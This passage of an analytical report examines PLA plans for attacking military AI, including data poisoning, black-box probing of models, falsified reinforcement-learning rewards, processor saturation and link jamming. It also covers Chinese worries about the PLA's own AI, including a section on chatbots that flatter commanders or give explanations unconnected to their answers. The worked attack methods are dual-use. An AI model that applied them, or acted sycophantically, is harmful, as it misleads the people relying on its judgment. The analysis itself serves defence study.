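The weakness of this route is that Blue can correct the labels once it captures the ground or flies a drone low enough to see torn rubber instead of steel. The same pictures then become excellent examples for training the model to recognise decoys. Red would rarely know whether the poisoned data had worked, been filtered out or been used against it, because it cannot see Blue's training process and has to judge from Blue's behaviour. A commander who plans an attack on the assumption that the enemy's software will miss a certain marking is taking a large risk on very little evidence.

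The document stores that Hershkovitz describes are a more promising wartime target because attacking them doesn't require the model to be retrained. A decision support system that looks up recent reports before recommending a plan can retrieve a false one on the day it arrives. The attacker only has to place the report where the system will find it, through a captured radio, a compromised account or a public website. This is more like planting a false report for a human reader than sabotaging a model, and an intelligence officer can check the report in the usual way, by asking who sent it and whether anyone else saw the same thing. But the officer may see only the system's summary, in which the false report has already been combined with others.

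Wartime poisoning is therefore possible mainly against an enemy that retrains its models quickly or lets its software read unchecked reports. Poisoning a model before a war is more plausible, and it better matches Xu and Shi's expectation of data deception in peacetime. Neither their essay nor the 2025 scheme, as Defense One describes it, includes a case in which the PLA has corrupted a training set.

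The attacker also cannot be sure where poisoned data will end up. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* contrasts data poisoning with contaminating an armoured vehicle's petrol, which does limited harm to civilians. Modern datasets mix civilian and military material, and their owners reuse and share them, so false data meant for a targeting system can spread to civilian infrastructure, humanitarian work or back to the sender. Chinese engineers who train on the same public photographs as their American counterparts would have to keep track of which ones their own side had altered, and a list shared widely enough to protect them would be a valuable target for theft.

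## Attacking algorithms, links and computing power

Besides using decoys and false data to change what an enemy's AI sees or learns, the 2025 *PLA Daily* scheme covers attacks on the software's reasoning and on the machines that run it. According to Defense One, the scheme's counter-algorithm operations use crafted inputs and "logic tricks", distort the reward signals from which some systems learn, and lead programs into fruitless searches. Other PLA commentary, which describes joint operations as a contest of algorithm against algorithm, adds two methods: testing how an enemy's algorithm makes decisions and manoeuvring in ways its training did not cover.

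### Finding out how a model decides

An attacker without a copy of the enemy's model can learn which features it relies on by changing one feature of the input at a time and checking whether the output changes.

Suppose a simple detector scores a vehicle by adding up a few weighted features. A truck scores 0.8, and its label flips if the score falls to zero. The attacker cools the truck's engine cover step by step, and the label flips after a change of 0.4 units. The attacker then restores the heat and blurs the truck's outline instead, which takes 0.8 units to flip the label. Both changes lowered the score by the same amount, so heat must count twice as much as outline. The attacker has learned this without seeing the detector's weights or scores, and now knows to spend money on cooling.

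If each test halves the remaining range, seven tests locate the flipping point to within 1 per cent, because 2⁷ is 128. A detector with 20 features would take 140 tests, which a laboratory can run in a few seconds. Companies sell software for similar jobs. Defense One describes RealSafe, made by the Chinese firm RealAI, which automatically builds test cases to fool a model and measures how well the model withstands them. RealAI markets it for defence, but the same methods are useful for attack.

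Probing is much harder in war, because each test may require a flight and the attacker never sees the label, only the enemy's response, such as sending a drone for a closer look or firing a missile. A commander may also hold fire for reasons unrelated to the software. If the enemy's behaviour reveals the label correctly four times out of five, repeating each test five times and taking the majority result cuts the error rate from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent, but raises the number of flights from 140 to 700.

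The model may also change in the meantime. *非对称作战博弈机理正在发生变化* (the mechanics of asymmetric warfare are changing), a *PLA Daily* essay of 16 June 2026, recommends using separate algorithm modules for different battlefields and quickly improving them with combat data. An attacker who flies 20 tests a day would need 35 days to complete the 700. If the enemy followed the essay's advice and updated the software every week, most of the results would be out of date before the attacker could use them, although such quick updates also make the model easier to poison.

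In *矛与盾的角力与争锋* (the contest of spear and shield), a *PLA Daily* essay of 21 July 2021 on drones and counter-drone defences, Yang Kai 杨凯 and Gao Qinglong 高庆龙 describe a historical case that resembles probing. In the Bekaa Valley in 1982, Israeli drones tempted Syrian crews to switch on their radars. Israel then destroyed more than ten air-defence missile sites with missiles that home in on radar emissions. The Israelis had exploited a predictable decision rule, but it was a simple one followed by human crews. Yang and Gao use the case to argue that drones need support from the whole joint force, so it is not evidence that anyone in the PLA has mapped a trained model by watching an enemy's behaviour.

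Chinese staff training would at least encourage the attempt. Morris and colleagues summarise another *PLA Daily* article, from May 2025, which recommends that planners quantify an enemy's vulnerabilities and model what it might do. Planners could apply these methods to an AI system as well as to a brigade if they had observed enough of the system's behaviour.

### False rewards and endless searches

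Some AI systems learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The program tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that have brought the highest rewards. An attacker who can falsify the reward can train the program to choose the wrong action without altering its input images or code.

Consider a program that assigns drones to targets and updates its estimate of how well each kind of strike works:

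new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate).

The program assigns a value of 0.6 to strikes on guns in open country and 0.2 to strikes on guns in one wood. The wood contains only decoys, rigged to smoke when hit. The program occasionally strikes the wood to check its estimate. Each time, the smoke causes the damage assessment to record a success, and the program receives a reward of 1. Its estimate for the wood rises to 0.28, then 0.35, and passes 0.6 after seven strikes. From then on, the program sends its drones to the wood first.

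Falsifying a program's rewards in wartime, like poisoning its data, works only if the program keeps learning in the field. An attacker could instead falsify rewards during development, but that means breaking into the developer's simulator, which is about as difficult as poisoning training data. A defender can counter the attack by confirming hits with a second source before counting them as rewards. Defense One does not say whether the Chinese scheme is meant for use during development or in combat, and gives no example of a reward attack that succeeded.

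An attacker can cause fruitless searches in programs that plan by looking ahead. A planner with three options at each of eight steps has 3⁸, or 6,561, possible sequences. If the attacker creates false openings, such as a bridge that looks undefended, and the planner sees five options at each step, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, sequences, about 60 times as many. Real planning software discards poor options early and stops when its time runs out, so the attack is more likely to produce a worse plan on time than to freeze the computer. The enemy may not notice that the plan is worse.

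### Manoeuvring outside the training data

Unexpected movement is the easiest of these methods to use because an army needs only its own vehicles and a rough idea of the enemy's training data. If an air-defence model was trained on aircraft that approach fast and level, a pilot can try to evade it by flying in slowly behind a row of hills.

Some of the effect does not depend on machine learning. Anyone or anything that predicts a target's path from its recent movement, whether a gunner or a neural network, will miss when the target turns, and pilots were evading gunners this way long before machine learning existed. An aircraft that turns at about three times the acceleration of gravity for four seconds ends up some 240 metres from where a straight-line prediction would put it.

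A learned classifier can also be confident when it is wrong. Many classifiers turn their score *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 0.8 becomes 69 per cent and a score of 8 becomes 99.97 per cent. The probability depends on how far an input lies from the line dividing the classes, not on how closely it resembles the training data, so a bizarre flight path can produce a very confident answer. An operator who has learned to check only the doubtful cases would accept that answer without checking it.

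But the model's confident answer may also be correct. An attacker who has not probed the model does not know which strange manoeuvre will cause which mistake, and some will only attract attention. A manoeuvre also becomes less effective with use, because the enemy can record it and add it to the next training set. An army therefore has a reason not to rehearse its best manoeuvres in view of satellites.

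A unit could test this idea with fairly few resources by flying odd patterns in front of its own side's recognition software and counting the errors. None of the drills that Defense One describes included such a test.

### The 2024 soft-kill list

The 2024 study by PLA researchers that listed data pollution and backdoor insertion as soft-kill techniques also listed "reversal" and adversarial attacks, according to Defense One. Reversal probably means reconstructing a model's training data or inner workings from its answers. That would make it a way to prepare an attack, like probing.

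Defense One gives neither the study's title nor its authors' names, and mentions no experiment. From this account, the study appears to be a list of methods. It shows that PLA researchers know the standard methods in the international literature on AI security, but such a list can mix methods that have never worked outside a laboratory with ones any competent intruder could use.

Other Chinese work from that year is conceptual. Tong Shouwei 童寿维 and Huang Shuhai 黄树海 (2024), of an engineering institute in Chongqing, examined combat scenarios, equipment and new technologies in *智能化战争的攻防问题与发展动向* (offensive and defensive operations and future trends of intelligent warfare), and drew lessons for building up intelligent forces. An article of this kind can influence what an army studies, but it does not measure whether an attack works.

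To measure that, researchers have to attack a particular model and count its failures, and the count means little without a baseline. Suppose a model that recognises vehicles in radar images gets 20 out of 100 pictures wrong before an attack and 60 wrong after it. A paper could report a 60 per cent success rate. But if the 60 errors include the original 20, the attack defeated only 40 of the 80 pictures that the model had read correctly, a success rate of 50 per cent.

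It also matters whether the test was digital or physical. In a digital test, the researcher changes the numbers in a stored image before giving it to the model. A real attacker has to change the radar echo itself, for example by fixing metal reflectors to a vehicle, and these can only brighten certain spots. A digital attack that slightly darkens some pixels and brightens others may have no physical equivalent. Tests also often give the attacker the model's weights, which an enemy would guard closely. A high success rate under those conditions shows that the model has a weakness, but not whether an attacker could exploit it in the field.

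### Destroying computers or keeping them busy

The third part of the *PLA Daily* scheme targets computing power. Defense One summarises its hard-kill methods as physical and cyber attacks on data centres and links. The soft-kill method is saturation, which fills the battlefield with electromagnetic noise to tie up scarce processors and slow decisions.

The physical attacks need no new technology. Iranian drones struck data centres in the Gulf in 2026, and a large computing centre is a fixed building with conspicuous power lines and cooling equipment. The effect of such a strike depends on where the enemy runs its models. A headquarters that sends every satellite picture to one distant centre loses its analysis if the centre burns or someone cuts the cable, while a drone that carries its own small model can still recognise trucks. A model also survives the destruction of a building if its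 owner has copied the weights somewhere else, although running a large model still requires another set of powerful machines.

Saturation mainly threatens the small computers that armies carry into the field, which are limited by weight, heat and electricity. If a drone needs 200 watts to fly and 20 watts for its computer, and its battery lasts 30 minutes, doubling the computer's power use would cut the flight to 27.5 minutes. The larger computer would also weigh more. Designers therefore have a reason to fit a computer that can handle little more than the expected load.

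Queueing theory shows how costly that economy can be. If objects arrive for analysis at random, and the time each takes also varies at random, the average time from arrival to answer is

T = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

If a field computer can analyse 100 objects a second and receives 80, each object takes 0.05 seconds on average, including time in the queue. If an attacker adds 19 false objects a second, the average rises to a full second, although the total load has grown by less than a quarter. If the attacker adds 40, the queue grows by 20 objects every second. After a minute, 1,200 objects are waiting, and a new one has to wait 12 seconds. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 3.6 kilometres in that time.

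The same attack would barely slow a server that can analyse 1,000 objects a second. The average time per object would rise from 1.09 milliseconds with 80 arrivals a second to 1.14 with 120.

But plain noise does not necessarily create this extra work. Many radars set their detection threshold relative to the noise around them, to keep the rate of false alarms roughly constant. When a jammer raises the noise, the threshold rises too, so the radar detects less and its computer may have less to do. To keep the processor busy, the attacker has to send signals that look enough like targets to pass the threshold.

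These false targets can create a lot of extra computation for software that tracks moving objects, which must decide which new echo belongs to which known track. With 20 tracks and 20 echoes, there are 400 possible pairs. Adding 180 false echoes raises the number to 4,000, and if the software opens a new track for every false echo, there are 40,000 possible pairs on the next sweep. Good software avoids most of this work by comparing only echoes and tracks that are close together, so an attacker would do better to cluster the false targets around the real ones.

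The stage that recognises objects in a picture is often less exposed, because a basic neural network performs the same multiplications whether the picture shows an empty field or a hundred trucks. The extra load falls on the later stages, which track the objects, rank them and recommend what to do.

Chinese firms sell equipment that an army could use for saturation. According to Defense One, Chengdu M&S Electronics offers devices that generate false target signals and simulators that play back hostile radar and communications signals. Balu Electronics sells simulators that create complex electromagnetic environments and interfere with several targets at once. Such equipment is also useful for training radar crews. Neither product list includes information on how much false traffic would overload an AI system, or whether anyone has tried to do this.

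### Jamming the link between a machine and its controller

Jamming often appears in the same lists as adversarial examples, but it works differently. A jammer that blocks a drone's radio leaves its recognition model as accurate as before. The controller can no longer send orders or receive pictures, and the drone does whatever its designers chose for that case, such as circling, flying home or continuing alone. (Chinese writers who favour more autonomy start from this last possibility.)

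A jammer has a great advantage when it is closer to the drone than the controller is. In open air, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the controller is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 1 kilometre from it, the jamming signal at the drone is 100 times as strong as the controller's.

The defender can respond by changing frequency. A jammer that has to cover ten bands at once can put only a tenth of its power into each, so its advantage in the example falls from 100 times to 10 times. If it has to cover 200 bands, its signal reaches the drone at half the strength of the controller's, and the orders may get through.

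The PLA practises defending against this kind of attack. In *“中军帐”静下来了* (the command tent has gone quiet), Zhu Baiyan 朱柏妍 (2026) describes an anti-jamming drill for a new command data system. When the system detected strong electromagnetic suppression at one node, it switched the data link to a backup band and alerted the command posts, and the link stayed up throughout. The *PLA Daily* report does not give the jamming power or state whether the jammer tried to follow the link to its new band, which would have made the drill much harder.

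In *“电磁先锋”出击* (the "electromagnetic vanguard" goes into action), Yu Hongchun 余红春, Chen Fei 陈飞 and colleagues (2026) report on a graduation exercise at the Air Force Early Warning Academy that combined real and virtual units. Blue aircraft approached behind strong jamming, and the student commanding Red's radars ordered countermeasures. Radar units in several places then picked up the aircraft again from different directions. Spreading out the radars probably helped, since jamming is most effective against a radar pointed straight at the jammer. The directing staff then announced that a radar-homing missile had locked on to one site. The student ordered the site to move and switched on hidden radars to fill the gap.

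Blue students also released a drone swarm for reconnaissance and simulated strikes. The account describes human crews dealing with jamming, but no attempt to deceive recognition software or cut the swarm off from its controllers.

Machine learning may change the contest by helping each side choose its frequencies. Chen's *'New form of war'*, a report for the *South China Morning Post*, describes Chinese industry experts who want to combine AI with radio equipment to build faster radars and communications that confuse enemy jammers. One proposed use is predicting, hours in advance, which frequencies will be good for long-range transmission. *浅析电磁空间博弈智能化演进* (a brief analysis of how the electromagnetic contest is becoming intelligentized), a July 2026 article on the military's news site, predicts that machine learning, data mining and swarm intelligence will influence and perhaps even decide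 the course and outcome of joint operations.

Chinese engineers have tested one part of this idea in simulation. The method in *Automatic Generation of General Electromagnetic Countermeasures under an Unknown Game Paradigm* trains a population of electronic-warfare strategies, because a strategy that beats the current opponent may lose to a future one. The program repeatedly searches for the best response to the existing strategies and adds it to the population. A second learning process orders the training so that difficulty increases in useful steps.

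The main measure is exploitability, the amount that an ideal opponent could gain against a strategy. For example, a radar might choose between two frequencies while a jammer tries to guess which one. The jammer wins a point for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess. If the radar uses frequency A 70 per cent of the time, a jammer that always picks A wins 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points a round on average. If the radar chooses evenly and at random, no jammer can expect to gain anything.

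In tests on MaCA, a simulated electromagnetic battlefield, the method reached lower exploitability, and strategies trained in simple settings carried over to larger and more complicated games. This is better evidence than a newspaper essay provides, but it covers only the moves the simulator allows, and a real opponent could use a frequency, antenna or trick that the programmers left out. The experiment also did not try to fool a recognition model, so it supports the idea of learned jamming but provides little evidence about adversarial examples.

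Deceptive signals can mislead a system as well as interrupt its links. Yang and Gao cite Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 stealth drone in December 2011, which they attribute to electronic deception based on unspecified public information. The usual explanation of how this could work is that false satellite-navigation signals make an aircraft miscalculate its position, so it lands in the wrong place even though its autopilot is working correctly. Even if this account is correct, the deception affected navigation, not a target-recognition model.

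Some drones receive their orders through a thin fibre-optic cable instead of by radio, so jammers cannot block the signal. However, the cable limits how far the drone can fly, and it can snag or break. Cheung and McReynolds (2025), in *PRC Lessons from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, report that Chinese analysts have followed Russia's use of these drones, including one that destroyed an American-made Abrams tank in the Kursk region.

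### Breaking up a swarm

Yang and Gao say a defender should attack a drone swarm as a system. Their ways to "break the swarm, destroy the network and cut the links" (破群、毁网、断链) include strikes on the mother ship that launches the drones and on the nodes that connect them. They would also send other drones against the swarm, along with groups of aircraft, guns and other weapons. The weapons they propose include lasers, high-power microwaves and jamming, as well as ordinary air defence.

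Whether cutting links disables a swarm depends on how its drones communicate. If one drone in a swarm of 20 relays all communication, losing it isolates the other 19. If each drone can instead talk to three neighbours, and jamming has a one-in-two chance of breaking each link, a drone has a one-in-eight chance of losing all three. This assumes the links fail independently, but a strong jammer nearby may well block all three together.

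The PLA wants networks that survive such attacks. In *战场一张网 万物可“智联”* (one battlefield network, everything intelligently connected), Li Yue 李玥, Liu Qi 刘琦 and Jia Qilong 贾启龙 (2026) present the ideas of Yin Hao 尹浩, a communications researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences. In Yin's design, the network immediately detects damage to a node, and the routers then jointly find a path around it. Terminals, routers and control equipment would all be able to sense and analyse the network's state to some degree. A force with such a network would be hard to isolate with a few jammers, but the network might be vulnerable to saturation because every router would also be a small computer with limited capacity. The article explains a concept for general readers and reports no test.

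Lasers burn drones one at a time, which gives a large swarm an advantage. Suppose a laser needs three seconds for each drone, and a swarm of 40 approaches at 30 metres a second from 2 kilometres away. The laser has about 67 seconds to destroy 22 drones, and the other 18 get through. A microwave beam can damage the electronics of several drones at once, but its strength falls with distance. These limits help explain why experts at the People's Armed Police's engineering university would combine both weapons with radar and jamming, as Cheung and McReynolds found. The same experts discuss using AI to decide which drones to stop first, which would mean the defender also had a model that the enemy could deceive.

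Jamming is also attractive because of cost, since one transmitter can affect many cheap machines without using up a missile on each. Yang and Gao price a Predator drone at about 3 million dollars and an F-22 fighter at about 123 million, and argue that the side defending against drones usually spends far more than the attacker. Wang Ya'nan 王亚男, an aerospace expert whom Cheung and McReynolds cite, said in 2025 that traditional countermeasures often cost hundreds of times as much as the drones they are meant to stop.

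Most of Yang and Gao's evidence comes from abroad. Besides the Bekaa Valley and the RQ-170, they cite the fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh and a British air force unit formed in 2020 to work with swarms. Cheung and McReynolds mention a more dramatic Chinese claim about the Jiutian, a large drone that can carry smaller ones. It reportedly released 200 micro-drones in a battlefield test in Syria, and they kept 95 per cent of their formation under heavy electromagnetic interference. The claim comes from Baijiahao, a platform where users publish their own articles, and deserves little weight. Even if true, it would not show whether orders and targets still reached the drones, which is the important question, because drones can hold a formation just by keeping a fixed distance from their neighbours.

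## Weaknesses Chinese writers see in the PLA's own AI, and the defences they propose

Chinese writers have worried for years that an enemy could deceive, poison and jam the PLA's AI, as the PLA plans to do to an enemy's. The fullest collection of these worries is Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which CSET published in June 2024. It examines what Chinese defence experts thought was holding back their military's AI, whereas most earlier foreign studies had concentrated on what the PLA hoped to build.

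### What 59 journal articles admitted

Bresnick searched a 30 March 2023 snapshot of a large Chinese database of academic journals for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts combined AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". Bresnick removed the irrelevant ones, read the remaining 130 in full, and found that 59 discussed obstacles to military AI. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of the 59, engineers and researchers in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

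These search terms favour articles on deterrence and escalation, and would have missed an engineering paper on adversarial examples that never mentioned weapons. Bresnick also did not count how many authors shared each worry. Because Chinese authors can damage their careers by criticising the PLA openly, Bresnick treated a recommendation to develop something as a sign that the author thought the PLA needed to improve in that area. This is a reasonable way to read censored writing, but an engineer who works on 5G networks has a reason to recommend them whether or not the PLA lacks them.

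Chinese military writers called existing AI "weak", meaning that it could handle only narrow tasks with clear boundaries, and wrote that it could not tell combatants from civilians. They complained that nobody could explain a neural network's outputs or predict its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. Some called AI's vulnerability to specialised attacks on software or hardware an Achilles' heel, and some wrote that networks trained on too little data remained vulnerable to adversarial examples. Others feared that an opaque algorithm in a nuclear early-warning system could raise a false alarm and start a war.

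China was short of combat data partly because it had not fought a war for more than four decades and its exercises lacked the scale and intensity of real fighting. Some of the data it did have was on paper, and researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military seldom digitised these records, which made them less accurate and harder to share. Other writers pointed out that combat data is hard to label credibly because of the confusion of battle and the enemy's deceptions. Blue Force would have faced this problem with the decoys at Zhurihe.

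The authors feared that intruders in military networks would tamper with algorithms, destroy data or contaminate training sets. They noted that larger data sets are harder to protect, and that a country may not know whether an adversary is already inside its networks. One article used a 2011 cyberattack on American drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada as evidence that even the most advanced militaries are open to intrusion.

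Chinese writers worried about communications mainly because drones produce more video than military links can carry in real time. Jamming can also break a drone's link to its ground station, and underwater vehicles can hardly communicate over long distances. A senior figure in a Chinese industry association wrote that domestic sensors remained well below the best foreign ones. Other authors feared that enemies would fool Chinese sensors with false targets and camouflage, which the PLA itself recommends using against its enemies.

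Chinese writers also complained that developers worked in "scattered and chaotic conditions", without shared rules for data, algorithms or interfaces, so their systems were incompatible. They said testing was expensive and sometimes dangerous, could not cover every situation a weapon might meet in war, and lacked an agreed way to measure how intelligent a system was.

Bresnick concluded that most of the experts who discussed AI's shortcomings doubted that militaries could use the technology responsibly and effectively as it stood between 2020 and 2022. Nearly all the articles predate both ChatGPT and the October 2022 American export controls on advanced chips, and many of their authors had no access to the PLA's secret work. The survey is good evidence of what Chinese specialists were willing to publish at the time, but not of how well Chinese military AI works now.

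Later writers repeat many of these complaints, but they have seen the systems used more. In *以工程化思维推进算法转化应用* (using an engineering mindset to put algorithms to use), a *PLA Daily* essay of 11 June 2026, Zeng Zilin 曾子林 and Zheng Zhengbing 郑征兵 wrote that models with excellent laboratory scores often adapt badly, become less stable and resist interference poorly once they reach a real training ground. They blamed researchers for pursuing high scores under ideal conditions.

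*PLA Daily* has also written about AI and data much more often. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles by keyword. The number linking AI to training data, data quality or data governance rose more than eightfold, from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first half of 2026. Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems grew only 2.6-fold between 2018 and 2025.

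### Chatbots that hide their reasoning or flatter the user

The older worry about explanation also applies to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, PLA researchers warned that such models are black boxes whose users see an answer but cannot follow the calculation that produced it. Asking the chatbot for its reasons doesn't solve the problem, because it produces the explanation the same way it produces the answer, by choosing likely words. The explanation may have little to do with what determined the answer, so a staff officer who receives a plausible plan with plausible reasons still has to check the facts elsewhere.

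A *PLA Daily* article of 9 June 2026 also warned of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, even when this means endorsing obvious errors. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that the writer blamed training methods and human feedback. Developers commonly train chatbots to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly, so a chatbot learns to agree with users if the raters prefer answers that agree with them. The writer feared that sycophancy would enclose commanders in "information cocoons", with distorted assessments supporting decisions they had already made.

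A small calculation shows how much harm simple agreement can do. A commander thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the enemy will attack from the north. An adviser who is right four times out of five, and who has reached a view independently, also says north. The probability should then rise to

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.62,

or about 90 per cent. But if the adviser is a chatbot that always agrees with the commander, its answer contains no information, and the probability should stay at 70 per cent. A commander who treats the chatbot as independent will feel 90 per cent sure and may send the reserves north.

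A chatbot can reinforce a commander's first impression without being attacked. If the enemy used decoys to create that impression, the chatbot strengthens the deception, even if the enemy did not know the commander was using one.

### Faults that arise without an enemy

The *PLA Daily* report *“数智参谋”的算法升级了* (the "digital staff officers" have upgraded their algorithms), from July 2026, describes several faults that no attacker caused. The "digital staff officers" are a team of engineers who build AI tools for combat units. A large model they trained on public data made large errors, so they replaced the data with records from real exercises. The new model still misread military terms such as "coordination" and "suppression", and the team had to correct its definitions. In an exercise the previous year, a system's target-recognition rate became abnormal, and the team's technicians had to adjust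 the algorithm.

Faults like these matter more when an enemy is looking for them. Suppose a recognition model misses a truck from one viewing angle in a thousand. If 1,000 trucks appear at random angles, the model misses about one. An enemy who discovers the angle can try to turn all 1,000 trucks that way. An error rate from ordinary testing is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform against an intelligent opponent.

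Defenders may not know whether a fault is an attack or an ordinary software problem. In *锻造可靠高效的“数智新军”* (forging a reliable and efficient "digital and intelligent new army"), Liu Fang 刘芳, Zou Zongren 邹宗仁 and Wang Lingshuo 王凌硕 (2026) describe a system that kept freezing at the end of 2025. It worked again after each restart and left no error log. Some people called this an ordinary compatibility problem and saw no reason for alarm, but the Party committee of the base responsible for information support disagreed. The missing log fits either explanation, because intruders try to leave no logs and many badly written programs fail to record their errors.

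An army can also corrupt its own data. Lim argues that Xi's purges of senior officers have given their subordinates a reason to report only good news, and that these reports go into the software meant to help commanders. If a brigade has 70 working vehicles out of 100 but always reports 90, planning software trained on its reports will predict 90. A plan that needs 80 vehicles will appear to have 10 to spare when it is 10 short. Comparing this brigade with others won't reveal the problem if they all exaggerate by about the same amount.

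Lim found that *PLA Daily* used the term "data fabrication" 6 times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission also warned against "fabricated training results" in new disciplinary rules. But Lim found no article that connected false reports written under political pressure with damage to military AI. Officers may not have made the connection, or they may not be allowed to publish it in the Commission's own newspaper. Lim accepts that open sources cannot settle which explanation is right. The argument that false reports damage military AI applies mainly to decision support systems that use reports written by people, since a model that learns from sonar recordings, for example, does not depend on readiness reports.

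### Foreigners who propose poisoning Chinese AI

The fear of deliberate poisoning has some basis, because military writers abroad have publicly proposed poisoning adversaries' AI. In June 2025, the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy at West Point, published an article on the subject by Major Aaron Conti, an army lawyer. Conti wanted the United States to corrupt the training data of countries such as China and Russia in peacetime, as covert action. Such an operation would require the president's formal approval and notice to Congress.

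Conti thought that an engineer working for the adversary would be the most effective way in, and also the riskiest. The engineer could introduce many small distortions over a long period, or plant a backdoor. Conti also saw an opportunity in the large number of Chinese AI doctoral students in the United States, more than nine tenths of whom stay after graduating. This figure supports the idea less than it seems to, because a graduate who stays in America is not labelling pictures for the PLA and could at most help to reach someone who is.

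The article describes nearly the same attack that the Chinese authors feared, but it expresses Conti's personal views and is not evidence that the United States has poisoned anything.

The Taiwanese proposal is more specific about its targets. Chang Chih-wei 張志威 (2026), a reserve army colonel, described Chinese wargaming software in a Taiwanese naval journal article, *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」* (on the transformation of Chinese communist wargaming). One system, Battle Skull, from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, automatically coordinates ships and aircraft in simulated battles. Another, Prophet, comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Chang, it can estimate where hidden units are from incomplete sensor data and past behaviour, which threatens Taiwan's plan to preserve its fleet by dispersing and hiding it.

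Chang wants Taiwan to develop electronic-warfare equipment that produces false heat, sound and electromagnetic signals consistent enough to look real, and to feed Chinese systems wrong or contradictory data. Ships and missile vehicles would also carry camouflage that changes with their surroundings, to defeat image recognition and software that combines data from several sensors. Chang hopes the false data will make Chinese AI "overfit", or misjudge the situation. Overfitting means learning the accidental details of training examples too closely, so false signals can cause it only if the PLA trains its AI on them, and are otherwise decoys.

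The article also mentions, without recommending it, another possible way to corrupt training data. Chang reports that China turns moves from its national wargaming competition, which is open to civilian universities, into training data for AI. A group of entrants could play a certain defence badly year after year to make it look weaker than it is. They would need many games to have much effect, and the organisers could limit the damage by giving more weight to strong players' games.

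### Controlling data from collection to labelling

The most direct defence against poisoning is to know where all training data came from and who has handled it. The "digital staff officers" took a step towards this by replacing public data with records from exercises, although they did it to improve accuracy. The change protects against a stranger who alters pictures on a public website, but not against a recruited engineer, a careless labeller or an officer who invents results. It also ties the model more closely to exercises that may not resemble war.

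Checking the data by hand catches crude poisoning with fairly little work. If an attacker has corrupted 100 pictures out of 10,000, a random check of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 10 are corrupt, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. The checker also has to recognise the bad picture, which is easy when someone has labelled a tank "empty ground". It is much harder when the label is correct and the attacker has faintly altered the picture itself, which Conti calls a clean-label attack.

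Some writers in Bresnick's survey recommended blockchains, shared records that are very hard to change afterwards. A blockchain can show that nobody has altered a picture since it entered the record, but not that the picture was genuine to begin with. If someone enters a false readiness report, it too becomes very hard to remove.

Controlling data also conflicts with the PLA's wish to share it. Liu Fang and colleagues describe units that treated their stored data as private property. One asked the Information Support Force, the branch that runs the PLA's networks, why it wanted to "take over" the unit's resources. Another put off changing its network interface because it feared its systems would stop working together, and a team spent three months on common interfaces and adapters before data could flow. Sharing gives engineers more examples to learn from and lets them compare different units'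 records, but it also means a single corrupted file can reach many more models.

Several authors in the CSET survey recommended reducing the need for data through transfer learning, which adapts a model trained on one problem to a similar one, and through methods that combine a few examples with human knowledge. An army that needs 500 pictures instead of 50,000 can more easily have two people check each one. But each picture then has much more influence on the model, and an attacker who gets five past the checkers has corrupted 1 per cent of the set.

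### Comparing several sensors

A force can also compare sensors that work in different ways, so a heater that fools an infrared imager must also fool a radar. The simplest rule accepts a target only when every sensor agrees. If each of three sensors detects 90 per cent of real guns and wrongly accepts 50 per cent of decoys, and their errors are independent, the rule accepts only 12.5 per cent of decoys but detects only 73 per cent of real guns.

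A majority vote avoids this loss. If a sensor accepts an object with probability *p*, the chance that at least two out of three accept it is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

With *p* at 0.9 for real guns, the vote accepts 97 per cent of them, more than any one sensor would. With *p* at 0.5 for decoys, it still accepts 50 per cent, the same as a single sensor. If better sensors accepted only 20 per cent of decoys, the vote would reduce this to about 10 per cent. Voting amplifies the sensors' existing tendency, so a decoy that fools each sensor more than half the time will fool the vote even more often.

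Some of the Chinese writers CSET surveyed hoped that large numbers of sensors would make up for China's difficulty in producing good ones. Greater numbers help only if each sensor is right more often than wrong and the sensors fail independently. Chang's false heat, sound and radio signals are meant to agree with one another, so they would cause different sensors to fail together. Comparing the sensors' readings also requires links that can carry all the data in time, and the same writers said the PLA struggled to combine radar, optical and sonar information.

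### Training on attacks and attacking one's own models

Zeng and Zheng want engineers to train military algorithms on adversarial examples from the battlefield. In ordinary training, engineers adjust a model's weights to reduce its errors on the training pictures. In adversarial training, they first look for the small change to each picture that does the most harm, and then reduce the errors on the changed pictures. In symbols, they choose weights *w* to minimise

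the average over all pictures *x* of: max loss(w, x + δ), where no pixel of δ exceeds ε.

Adversarial training reduces the sum of the absolute weights in the simple detector that adds up weighted pixels, because an attack's strength depends on that sum. When the sum was 100, changes of 0.01 per pixel lowered a truck's score from 0.8 to −0.2. If training reduces the sum to 40 and the same truck scores 0.5, the same attack lowers its score by only 0.4, to 0.1, and the detector still finds the truck.

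Because the detector no longer uses many faint clues, it may miss a truck half hidden under trees that it used to find, even when nobody is attacking. Training also takes much longer. If the search for the worst change needs ten steps per picture, each round requires about eleven times as much computing as before. Even with this training, if the attacker can change each pixel by 0.02 instead of 0.01, the score falls by 0.8, to −0.3. A bold patch painted on the roof is a different attack, and the engineers have to train against it separately.

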